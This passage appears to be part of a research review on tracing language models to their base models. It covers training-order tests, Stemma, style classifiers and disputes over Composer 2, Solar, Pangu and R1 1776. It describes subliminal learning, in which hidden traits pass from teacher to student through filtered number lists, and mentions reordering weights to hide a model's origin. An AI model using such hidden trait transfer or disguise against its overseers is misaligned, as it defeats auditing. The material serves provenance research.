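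Most of the variation in $\mu(x_i)$ comes from the texts themselves, since a proverb is easier to predict than a list of serial numbers. To remove some of it, Kuditipudi and colleagues divide each probability by the one an unrelated reference model gives the same text, and use $\log(\mu(x_i)/\mu_0(x_i))$ in place of $\log\mu(x_i)$. They tried this on Pythia, a family of open models with a public training order. Each size comes in two versions, one trained on the full text collection and one on a copy without duplicates ("deduped"). With 20 million tokens of queries to the deduped 6.9-billion-parameter model, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference model and 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference. It fell to $8 \times 10^{-20}$ when the reference was the other Pythia of the same size, which was trained on nearly the same text in a different order.

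### Which kinds of training weaken the trace

The team tested 29 models that other developers had built on Pythia and 12 from the OLMo family, one of which is a finished base model. The methods used to make the models included SFT, preference training and averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models. The p-value was below $10^{-4}$ for 38 of the 41 models, and at or below $10^{-8}$ for 34 of those 38.

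The three models that escaped detection all had 1.4 billion parameters and had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Their loss on the pretraining data was between 4.5 and 5.6, compared with about 3 for their base models. A rise of 1.5 means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of more than four. Few developers would accept that much damage to hide a model's origin.

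The table compares models built on the non-deduped Pythia 6.9B. The last column is the correlation that each p-value implies for the 100,000 texts in the sample.

| Further training | p-value | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴² | 0.080 |
| DPO on HH-RLHF | 2 × 10⁻¹³² | 0.077 |
| SFT on HH-RLHF | 5 × 10⁻¹²⁵ | 0.075 |
| PPO | 6 × 10⁻⁹⁶ | 0.066 |
| SFT on UltraChat | 1 × 10⁻⁵⁸ | 0.051 |
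| SFT on Tülu data | 5 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.034 |

The three SFT models differ more from one another than the first does from the DPO and PPO models. The data, learning rate and length of the run probably matter more here than the choice of method. The two HH-RLHF models also have counterparts with 1.4 and 12 billion parameters from the same developer, and at every size the DPO model kept a slightly stronger trace of the base model than the SFT model did.

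OLMo 2 7B allows a closer comparison. The p-value was about $10^{-14}$ for its official DPO and Instruct versions, and slightly lower for its SFT version. Another developer then trained the Instruct model further, separately with GRPO and with more SFT. The p-value was $2 \times 10^{-14}$ after GRPO and $2 \times 10^{-7}$ after SFT. For a million texts, those p-values correspond to correlations of about 0.0075 and 0.005. There is only one run of each kind, but the result fits the weight measurements, in which SFT usually changed a model more than reinforcement learning did.

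The trace also survives very long training. OLMo 7B went through its data more than once, with a new shuffle each time. After another 544 billion tokens, a test using 64 million tokens of queries still detected the order of the first pass ($p < 10^{-10}$). For OLMo 1.7, a test using 256 million tokens of queries detected it after another 2,300 billion tokens ($p < 10^{-4}$). Both models kept training on the same collection of text, so these runs don't show how well the trace would survive a switch to a new language or field.

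The test also turned up a labelling mistake in pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study how training unfolds. The model's probabilities showed no correlation with the order of the deduplicated data (p = 0.91), but a clear one with the order of the full collection (p ≈ $10^{-60}$). EleutherAI, which released the model, had apparently trained it on the full collection, which still contained duplicates.

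The test is harder but still possible when a service returns only text. The investigator can give the model the start of a training text, sample the next token and record whether it matches the original. For OLMo 7B, the p-value was $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$ with one sample for each of three million openings and $5.6 \times 10^{-7}$ with four samples each.

### Text from an unknown source

Sometimes a tester has only text, such as a social media account's posts, and no model to query. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two ways of linking such text to a base model.

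One test counts the short runs of tokens that the text shares with each training batch, then correlates the counts with the order of the batches. It needs a very large amount of text. For a Pythia checkpoint tested against its own training order, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. With 19.2 million tokens, it rose to between 0.04 and 0.09 after 10% to 30% more training, and to 0.29 after 43% more. A p-value of 0.04 from that much text is weak evidence, though Kuditipudi and colleagues take these results as a sign that the test withstands a good deal of further training.

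The other approach needs far less text but much more computing. The developer repeats the last stretch of pretraining several times from a saved checkpoint, shuffling the data differently each time. If the original model gives the unknown text a clearly higher probability than the retrained copies do, the text probably came from the original. With a 3-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. But the test lost its power once further training reached 1% of the original amount, even with 32,000 tokens.

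For larger models, the test used three existing versions of OLMo 2 7B that differ only in the order of their last 50 billion training tokens. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was 0.0014. That figure is too low because it treats the score as normally distributed, although the spread comes from only two comparison models. Correcting for this raises the p-value to about 0.12. More versions trained on reshuffled data would be needed to show that the method works at this scale.

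### Shared wrong answers

An investigator without the training order can look for answers that few other models would give. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compares models' choices on multiple-choice questions. Its name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars use shared variants to work out which copy descends from which.

The method starts with 3,000 MMLU questions and keeps those on which the source model picks the same wrong option, by a clear margin, in nearly every order of the options. It also drops questions on which an unrelated model tends to make the same mistake. The investigator then asks the suspect model the best 40 questions, each with its options in four different orders. The score is the share of those 160 answers that match the source model's choice.

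With Qwen2.5-7B as the source, its Instruct version matched its choice on 39 of the 40 selected questions, and the separately pretrained Qwen3-1.7B did so on 10. On 40 random questions, the figures were 32 and 21. Selecting the questions matters a great deal because most capable models agree on questions they get right.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method, Stemma, on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated pairs, Stemma found 87.8% of the related ones, and the best of four rival methods found 19.4%. Much of that gap arose because the rivals did badly when one model received plain text and the other a chat template. When every model received plain text, Stemma found 89.8% and the best rival 81.6%.

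These are good results for so few queries, but a 1% error rate is still too high when there are many candidate bases. The score isn't a p-value, and no theorem rules out two independent models learning the same mistakes from the same text. Zhang and colleagues say that a high score alone isn't sufficient proof. They also assume that the developer hasn't tried to change the suspect model's answers to such questions. Their headline figures combine fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled models, so they don't show whether SFT or reinforcement learning weakens the signal more.

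### Why similar answers don't prove descent

Chatbots are easy to tell apart by style. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified which chatbot wrote a new answer 97.1% of the time. Separate classifiers were right 88.9% of the time when the words were in random order and 91.8% when another model had translated the answers into Chinese. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) reports that such habits are often consistent within a family of models, so they might seem to reveal the base model.

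In two experiments by Sun and colleagues, a model's style followed its SFT data, which makes style a poor guide to the base model. They gave the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B the same SFT on conversations written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, when guessing would give 50%. They then trained one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on answers by Llama and another on answers by Gemma. A classifier could tell these two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

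The same problem affects attempts to find a model's closest relative. When the team left Grok out of the classifier's training data and then ran the classifier on Grok's answers, it assigned 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. Grok's answers therefore resemble ChatGPT's, but the classifier could only pick from the models in its training data, and the resemblance could come from training on ChatGPT's answers or on similar web text.

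Agreement on individual tokens is no more reliable. An earlier method by Nikolic and colleagues, one of Stemma's four rivals, measures how often two models produce the same next token. Using this method, Kuditipudi and colleagues found a similarity score of 0.80 between the two versions of Pythia 1.4B, which were trained independently on similar data, but only 0.77 between Pythia 1.4B and a model that another developer had fine-tuned from it. The method's p-value for the two independent models was about $10^{-5}$, which would count them as related.

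### Hidden traits that need a shared base

In distillation, a student model picks up its teacher's obvious style whatever base model it starts from. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that the student can also pick up less obvious traits, but mainly when it shares a base model with the teacher. They called this subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, in which the experimenter tells a teacher model that it loves cats, then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything but numbers. The experimenter then uses SFT to train a fresh copy of the same starting model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, this student names the cat more often than it did before training.

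The transfer of the trait doesn't seem to depend on any meaning in the numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within each answer eliminates the transfer. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports Schrodi and colleagues' finding that transfer depends on the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training mostly prevents it.

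Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, use activations to explain why traits don't usually pass between different models. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in one direction, and the student learns a similar shift because it helps to predict the teacher's numbers. Another model represents the trait differently, so the numbers shouldn't push it towards the same preference. In a test of this explanation with Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo 3 7B, steering OLMo along its own direction for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had written under that trait. The directions did work between the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo 3, so they survived the differences in post-training.

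Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why a shared start matters. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate its core. Let both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's training move it to $\theta_0 + \Delta$. The student learns to match the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. If the matrix $J$ describes how those outputs respond to small changes in the weights, the gap the student has to close is about $J\Delta$. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ then moves the student by $\eta J^T J\Delta$, and

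$$\Delta \cdot \big(\eta J^T J \Delta\big) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's first step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. For example, a model might have two weights and output their sum. If the teacher's weights moved by (1, 2), the output rose by 3, and the student's step is proportional to (3, 3), whose dot product with (1, 2) is positive. If they had moved by (1, −1), the output would not have changed and the student would learn nothing. If the student and teacher started from different weights, the gap between their outputs would also include the effects of every other difference between the two models, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

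The theorem covers only one small step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The student was trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on random noise, never on digits, yet it classified 55.3% of digits correctly, where chance is 10%. Its updates pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. Removing that component from each update reduced accuracy to 10.1%.

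However, a shared start isn't enough. Zhang and Chen used a teacher that had learned to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, and they trained some students to match only its ordinary digit outputs. Small convolutional networks passed on none of this confusion, and a narrow network of a simpler type passed on about 40%.

In language models the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the rank of the LoRA matrices and on the prompt. In one set of Qwen runs, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the system prompt matched the one in training, but only to 12.9% with no system prompt. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. It doesn't always depend on LoRA, though, since Kitkana and Arora's small networks showed it with all their weights trained. A failed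 transfer is therefore little evidence about whether two language models share a base. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* examines conditions under which traits can pass between different models, so a successful transfer isn't conclusive either.

### Who can run each test

The methods differ most in what they require from the developer of the base model.

| Method | Needed for the base model | Needed from the suspect | Result |
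|---|---|---|---|
| Training order | order of the data, unrelated reference model | probabilities or sampled tokens for 100,000 to several million texts | exact p-value |
| Matches with training batches | the data and its order | millions of tokens of text | p-value |
| Reshuffled copies | the data, a late checkpoint, computing for retraining | a few hundred tokens of text, with little further training | approximate p-value |
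| Stemma | probabilities of answer options | 160 answers | score without a p-value |
| Style | sample answers | sample answers | resemblance only |
| Subliminal learning | a copy to train | answers from a model with a known trait | no established test |

Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that enough queries for the training-order test would cost about $180 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini, which a company can afford. The main obstacle is that whoever runs the test must know the training order. A developer that keeps its data secret can still test a suspected copy, but outsiders can't check the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that such developers disclose the order of one harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, which would be enough for a third party to repeat the test.

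## Deployed products built on another company's model

Companies often sell products built on another developer's weights, and they don't always disclose it. In the clearest recent case, a label revealed the base model, and the companies then confirmed it. Two other accusations relied on simple statistics about the weights. One was wrong, and the other remains unresolved.

### Composer 2 and its launch

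Cursor makes a code editor in which AI agents write and change software. On 19 March 2026 it released Composer 2, a model for those agents. The launch post named no outside base model, but a user then noticed a model identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Moonshot confirmed this the next day in a post, reproduced by Willison (2026), that congratulated Cursor and said Moonshot was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation. It said Cursor had access to the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor also confirmed it, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), and its co-founder Aman Sanger called leaving Kimi out of Cursor's own post "a miss". Since Cursor had permission to use the model, the complaint was about disclosure.

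A label, rather than the model's behaviour, revealed that Composer 2 was built on a Moonshot model. Such labels are usually better evidence than anything a model writes, because the people who run the service choose them. Labels can still be wrong, as EleutherAI's mislabelled Pythia model shows, but both companies confirmed this one. Outsiders would have struggled to prove the link by testing, because they didn't have Composer 2's weights and the test based on training order would have needed Moonshot's help.

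### How Cursor trained it

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the base model and describes the training. Cursor compared candidate base models on how well they predicted its own code, how much they knew about programming and how well they kept track of a program's state. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. The training then had three parts:

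1. Continued pretraining on text that was mostly code, first in sequences of 32,000 tokens and then, more briefly, in sequences of 256,000.
2. A short round of SFT on selected coding tasks.
3. Large-scale reinforcement learning on software tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools that customers' agents use.

The reinforcement learning updated all the weights, never used a prompt twice and included a KL penalty. Cursor rewarded good style and clear communication as well as correct code, and penalised unnecessary length and poor use of tools, so the training wasn't pure RLVR. Cursor added some rewards during the run when the model picked up bad habits, such as writing long chains of reasoning in code comments.

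Cursor tested whether continued pretraining helps later reinforcement learning by training three versions of a smaller Qwen coding model. The versions received different amounts of continued pretraining, then the same SFT and reinforcement learning. Those that predicted code better after SFT earned higher rewards after a fixed number of reinforcement learning steps. Three versions of one model are a small sample, but the result supports the view that some gains from reinforcement learning depend on continued pretraining done shortly beforehand.

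The table compares Composer 2 with its base model, Kimi. Cursor ran both models in its own test setup. The middle column gives the scores Moonshot reported for Kimi.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's setup | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The gain is largest on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work sessions. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs, Composer 2 scored less than a point above Moonshot's figure for Kimi. Part of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning Cursor's tools and the kinds of requests its users make. The comparison covers all three parts of the training together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

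Cursor did track the reinforcement learning separately. Both the average score and the best score among several attempts rose throughout the run, on held-out tasks as well as on CursorBench. Cursor concludes that reinforcement learning increased the range of tasks the model could solve, and didn't just make its existing solutions more likely. The result is good evidence that both scores can rise together, which matters to the pass@k dispute, but more frequent use of existing solutions could also explain it. If a model solves a task in 1% of attempts, it has an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight tries. Raising the rate to 10% lifts that chance to 57%, even if training adds no new solutions.

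### How much of Kimi is left

eWeek reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead gives the figure as a quarter of the pretraining. If eWeek's version is right, Cursor used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as Moonshot used on Kimi, the base model.

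In May 2026, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which it trained from the same Kimi checkpoint. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share of the total compute at 85%, almost six times Kimi's share. If both companies' compute was counted the same way each time, Cursor used nearly twice as much compute to train Composer 2.5 as it did for the earlier version.

A company's share of the training compute doesn't measure how much of the base model survives. Reinforcement learning uses a great deal of compute to generate long attempts at each task, but the model learns only from the rewards those attempts earn. Most of a model's knowledge can therefore come from Kimi even when Cursor supplied three quarters of the compute used to train it.

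After each step of reinforcement learning, Cursor sent only the changes to the weights to the computers running the model. These changes compressed to a few gigabytes, while the whole model would take up more than 500 gigabytes even at four bits per weight. Each step evidently changed little of the stored model, much as Miahi and Belilovsky found in smaller models. But small changes add up over a long run, and the continued pretraining before reinforcement learning probably changed nearly every weight.

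Composer 2 kept Kimi's architecture, and all its later training started from Kimi's weights. Cursor's published tests cover only coding and the behaviour of a coding agent, so they don't show whether other traits survived, such as Kimi's knowledge of history, its ability in other languages or its political leanings. Alibaba's coding models lost some general ability in continued pretraining, and Composer 2 probably lost some too, though probably more in how it answers than in its knowledge.

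Cursor is now training new models from scratch, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, so its future models may not be built on another company's model.

### The false alarm over Solar Open 100B

South Korea's government funds a project to develop national AI models and requires entrants to train them from scratch. KoreaTechDesk reports that the science ministry looks for random starting weights and a complete training record, and disqualifies any model that reuses pretrained weights. One entrant, the start-up Upstage, submitted Solar Open 100B.

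On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, who runs another start-up, Sionic AI, accused Upstage of deriving Solar from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* says the accusation rested on a 96.8% similarity between some of the weights in the two models' normalisation layers (LayerNorm).

The measure was cosine similarity, which is misleading here because normalisation weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so the lists share a direction before training teaches the models anything. If two lists vary independently around their averages, their cosine similarity is about

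$$\cos(a,b) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+c_a^2)(1+c_b^2)}},$$

where $c$ is each list's standard deviation divided by its average. With a typical variation of 20% in both lists, the formula gives 0.96. Two models that have nothing to do with each other can therefore look almost identical.

Sionic AI later checked its own claim in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which subtracts each list's average before comparing the lists. This turns cosine similarity into an ordinary correlation. For comparison, the analysis also adds INTELLECT-3, which another company trained from GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's independently developed Phi-3.5-MoE.

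| Pair | Relation | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | derived | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and Phi | independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM and Phi | independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Solar scored closer to Phi than to GLM on the measure used to accuse it of copying GLM. Matching layers of Solar and GLM had an average similarity of 0.950, barely above the 0.940 for mismatched layers. Comparing either model with Phi before making the accusation would have shown that a high score on this measure does not by itself indicate copying.

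Sionic AI still says that normalisation weights alone can't settle whether one model derives from another. That seems too cautious for ordinary fine-tuning. In INTELLECT-3, training changed more than 90% of these weights in the first three layers, yet their correlation with GLM's stayed close to 1. If Upstage had simply fine-tuned GLM, a similar correlation should have been visible. The caution makes more sense if a developer reorders a model's dimensions to hide its origin, since that would destroy the correlation without changing the model's output.

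Training records are better evidence against a disguised copy. At a public session on 2 January, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, while some 2,000 watched online, according to Digital Today. KoreaTechDesk reports that the loss in these records started high and gradually fell while MMLU scores rose, as expected of a model trained from random weights. Ko apologised the next day and said that, because of the project's national importance, the accusation had been made before further checks.

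Some of Upstage's arguments were weaker than its records. Kim pointed out that the disputed weights make up about 0.0004% of the model, which is a fair objection to drawing conclusions from them. But Kim also took this to show that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. That doesn't follow, because the comparison behind the accusation didn't cover those weights.

Kim also said that Solar's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, shares only 41% of its vocabulary with the other model's, while related tokenizers usually share more than 70%. This fits independent training but doesn't prove it. A developer can replace an existing model's tokenizer or train a model from scratch with someone else's.

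### The unresolved claim about Pangu Pro MoE

In July 2025 a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community made a similar accusation against Huawei. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, a claim Huawei denied. Upcycling means turning an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, usually by copying its MLP layers several times, and then training it further. Each token passes through only some of the copies.

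For each layer, the method computes the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four attention matrices, Q, K, V and O. This gives four lists per model, with one number per layer in each. The method rescales each list to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, then correlates it with the same list from the other model. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927.

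Yoon and colleagues had more evidence for their claim than Ko did at first. They compared a dozen models and found that most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. They also found that the lists for known descendants, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba upcycled from a smaller Qwen model, closely followed those of the originals. The MLP weights of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also showed similar patterns.

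The evidence is still weak. Most pairs of models had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7, so this measure is far from zero even for unrelated models. Weight sizes often change gradually with depth, and any two lists that rise steadily from the first layer to the last correlate strongly, whatever their origin. Correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, a range the team treated as normal variation between models from one developer. A value of 0.927 is only slightly higher, and the team made too few comparisons to say how often unrelated models would reach it.

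The method also discards the best evidence, the order of the internal units, on which the permutation test relies. Shuffling a matrix leaves its standard deviation unchanged, so the measure can't use that order. Yoon and colleagues present this as a strength because reordering the units doesn't change the result. But the method reduces billions of weights to a few dozen numbers per matrix type.

When Li, Tong and colleagues tested the same statistic, it missed a real descendant and matched an unrelated model, so the correlation alone isn't enough to support an accusation of plagiarism. But the models in that test were small, and Yoon and colleagues warn that their method may not work below a billion parameters, so these errors don't prove that it was wrong about Pangu.

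Other details don't settle whether Pangu came from Qwen. The two models use different tokenizers, and to explain this Yoon and colleagues guess that Huawei replaced the unmatched token embeddings with random ones. Huawei also reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens. Yoon and colleagues take the correlation as proof that a fingerprint can survive that much training, but this assumes that Pangu came from Qwen.

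### R1 1776 and what remained of DeepSeek's censorship

Perplexity, an American search company, said openly that it had built R1 1776 on DeepSeek-R1. It wanted to remove DeepSeek-R1's refusal to discuss subjects that the Chinese government censors, while keeping the rest of the model's behaviour.

Perplexity used SFT to remove Chinese censorship from DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes how human experts listed about 300 censored topics and a classifier then found 40,000 prompts on those topics in several languages. Perplexity fine-tuned the model on these prompts paired with answers. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that Perplexity hasn't disclosed where it got the answers.

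Perplexity tested the fine-tuned model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human judges and language models. *R1 1776* describes the model as fully uncensored and equal to the original in mathematics and reasoning. If so, a fairly small round of SFT removed a trained behaviour with little damage to the model's skills.

The censorship had not been fully removed. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined a smaller version of the model, with 70 billion parameters. At its original 16-bit precision, it refused none of ten groups of topics sensitive to the Chinese government, but it refused all ten after quantization to 8 bits, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. Perplexity was running the quantized model in its paid service, although it had evaluated a less censored one. It fixed the problem by 8 April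 2025.

The smaller version started as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on answers written by R1 and Perplexity then trained further. Llama refused none of the topics in this part of the tests, whereas DeepSeek's version refused them. Distillation had evidently introduced DeepSeek's censorship into Meta's weights, and quantization brought it back after Perplexity had trained it away.

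The reason quantization had this effect is unknown. *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing* suggests that the fine-tuning may have produced a fragile mechanism that rounding errors broke. A comment on it proposes that the fine-tuning changed the weights by less than the gap between adjacent 8-bit values, so rounding undid the changes.

The second explanation is probably too simple. Suppose the gap is 0.0016 and fine-tuning moves each weight by 0.0001. About one weight in 16 will cross a rounding boundary and move by the full 0.0016, while the other 15 stay where they were. The average change is still 0.0001, but it is concentrated in a few weights. DARE concentrates an update in the same way, and SFT models kept most of their abilities under it. The noise could still upset a delicate balance between answering and refusing, which fits the first explanation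 better. No experiment has yet tested either explanation on this model.

How a company serves a model can affect its answers even without further training. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to several models. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed clearly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but answers from a version of R1 hosted by Amazon did not. The two versions of R1 gave nearly indistinguishable answers to 100 sensitive questions about the United States. A fair test of what R1 1776 changed therefore requires serving it and the original R1 in the same way.

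Microsoft produced a rival version of R1, trained on about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics with reported biases and 110,000 safety examples. It tested this model, the original R1 and R1 1776 on 3,300 blocked prompts in 11 languages. Microsoft reports in *MAI-DS-R1* that its model answers most of the previously blocked questions and does better than R1 1776 on safety benchmarks. The safety comparison comes from a competitor, and safety benchmarks don't measure how much censorship remained.

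Microsoft also used R1 itself and internal models to write answers for the training data. This suggests that at least some of the blocked knowledge was still in R1, and that SFT mainly had to change when the model produced it.

### Why a model's own name is weak evidence

Asking a product to identify itself is a simple but unreliable way to look for a hidden base model, because a language model has no access to a record of its own training. It predicts a likely reply, and three things besides its base model can determine that reply.

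The name a chatbot gives itself can come from three sources. The first is the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company places before a conversation. If these include the product's name, the model will usually repeat it, whichever weights the product runs on. The second is the training text. The web contains many conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT, so another company's model may learn to introduce itself the same way. The third is distillation. If a developer trains on another model's answers without removing the places where it names itself, SFT teaches the new model to use that name. The Olmo team had to filter out such answers and add examples with the correct name.

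Bayes' rule shows how much a name should count:

$$\frac{P(\text{derived}\mid\text{name})}{P(\text{not derived}\mid\text{name})} = \frac{P(\text{derived})}{P(\text{not derived})}\times\frac{P(\text{name}\mid\text{derived})}{P(\text{name}\mid\text{not derived})}.$$

Suppose 30% of the models built on a company's weights sometimes give that company's name, but so do 20% of other models, because they learned from the answers of that company's models. Models built on those weights are then only 1.5 times as likely as others to give the name. If a product had a 9% chance of being built on those weights, hearing it give the name raises that chance to about 13%.

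If a product doesn't give the other model's name as its own, that is equally weak evidence of independence, since a few hundred training examples or one line in the system prompt can give it a different name. Sometimes no single name would be accurate. The 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 combines an architecture and original weights from Meta, a style of reasoning from DeepSeek and later training from Perplexity.

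### The cases side by side

| Product | Possible base | Training after the base | Main evidence | Was it derived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | continued pretraining, SFT, reinforcement learning | identifier, then both companies' statements | yes |
| R1 1776 | DeepSeek-R1 | SFT | developer's own announcement | yes |
| Solar Open 100B | GLM-4.5-Air | fine-tuning, according to the accusation | training records, near-zero correlation | very probably not |
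| Pangu Pro MoE | Qwen2.5-14B | upcycling and continued pretraining, according to the accusation | correlation of attention statistics | unresolved |

People's knowledge and records settled more of these cases than tests did. Cursor and Perplexity knew what they had started from, and Upstage could show how its model had developed. Technical evidence mattered most for Solar, where a better measure showed that the original one was misleading.

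Of these disputes, only the one over Pangu could still benefit from a better test, because outsiders have the weights of both models. They could compare the order of the units in the attention matrices and look for Qwen's original units inside Pangu's experts. An upcycled model should retain both kinds of trace unless its developer deliberately scrambled them, while separately trained models should match only by chance. Running the test on Alibaba's upcycled model and several unrelated models would show whether it still works after upcycling.
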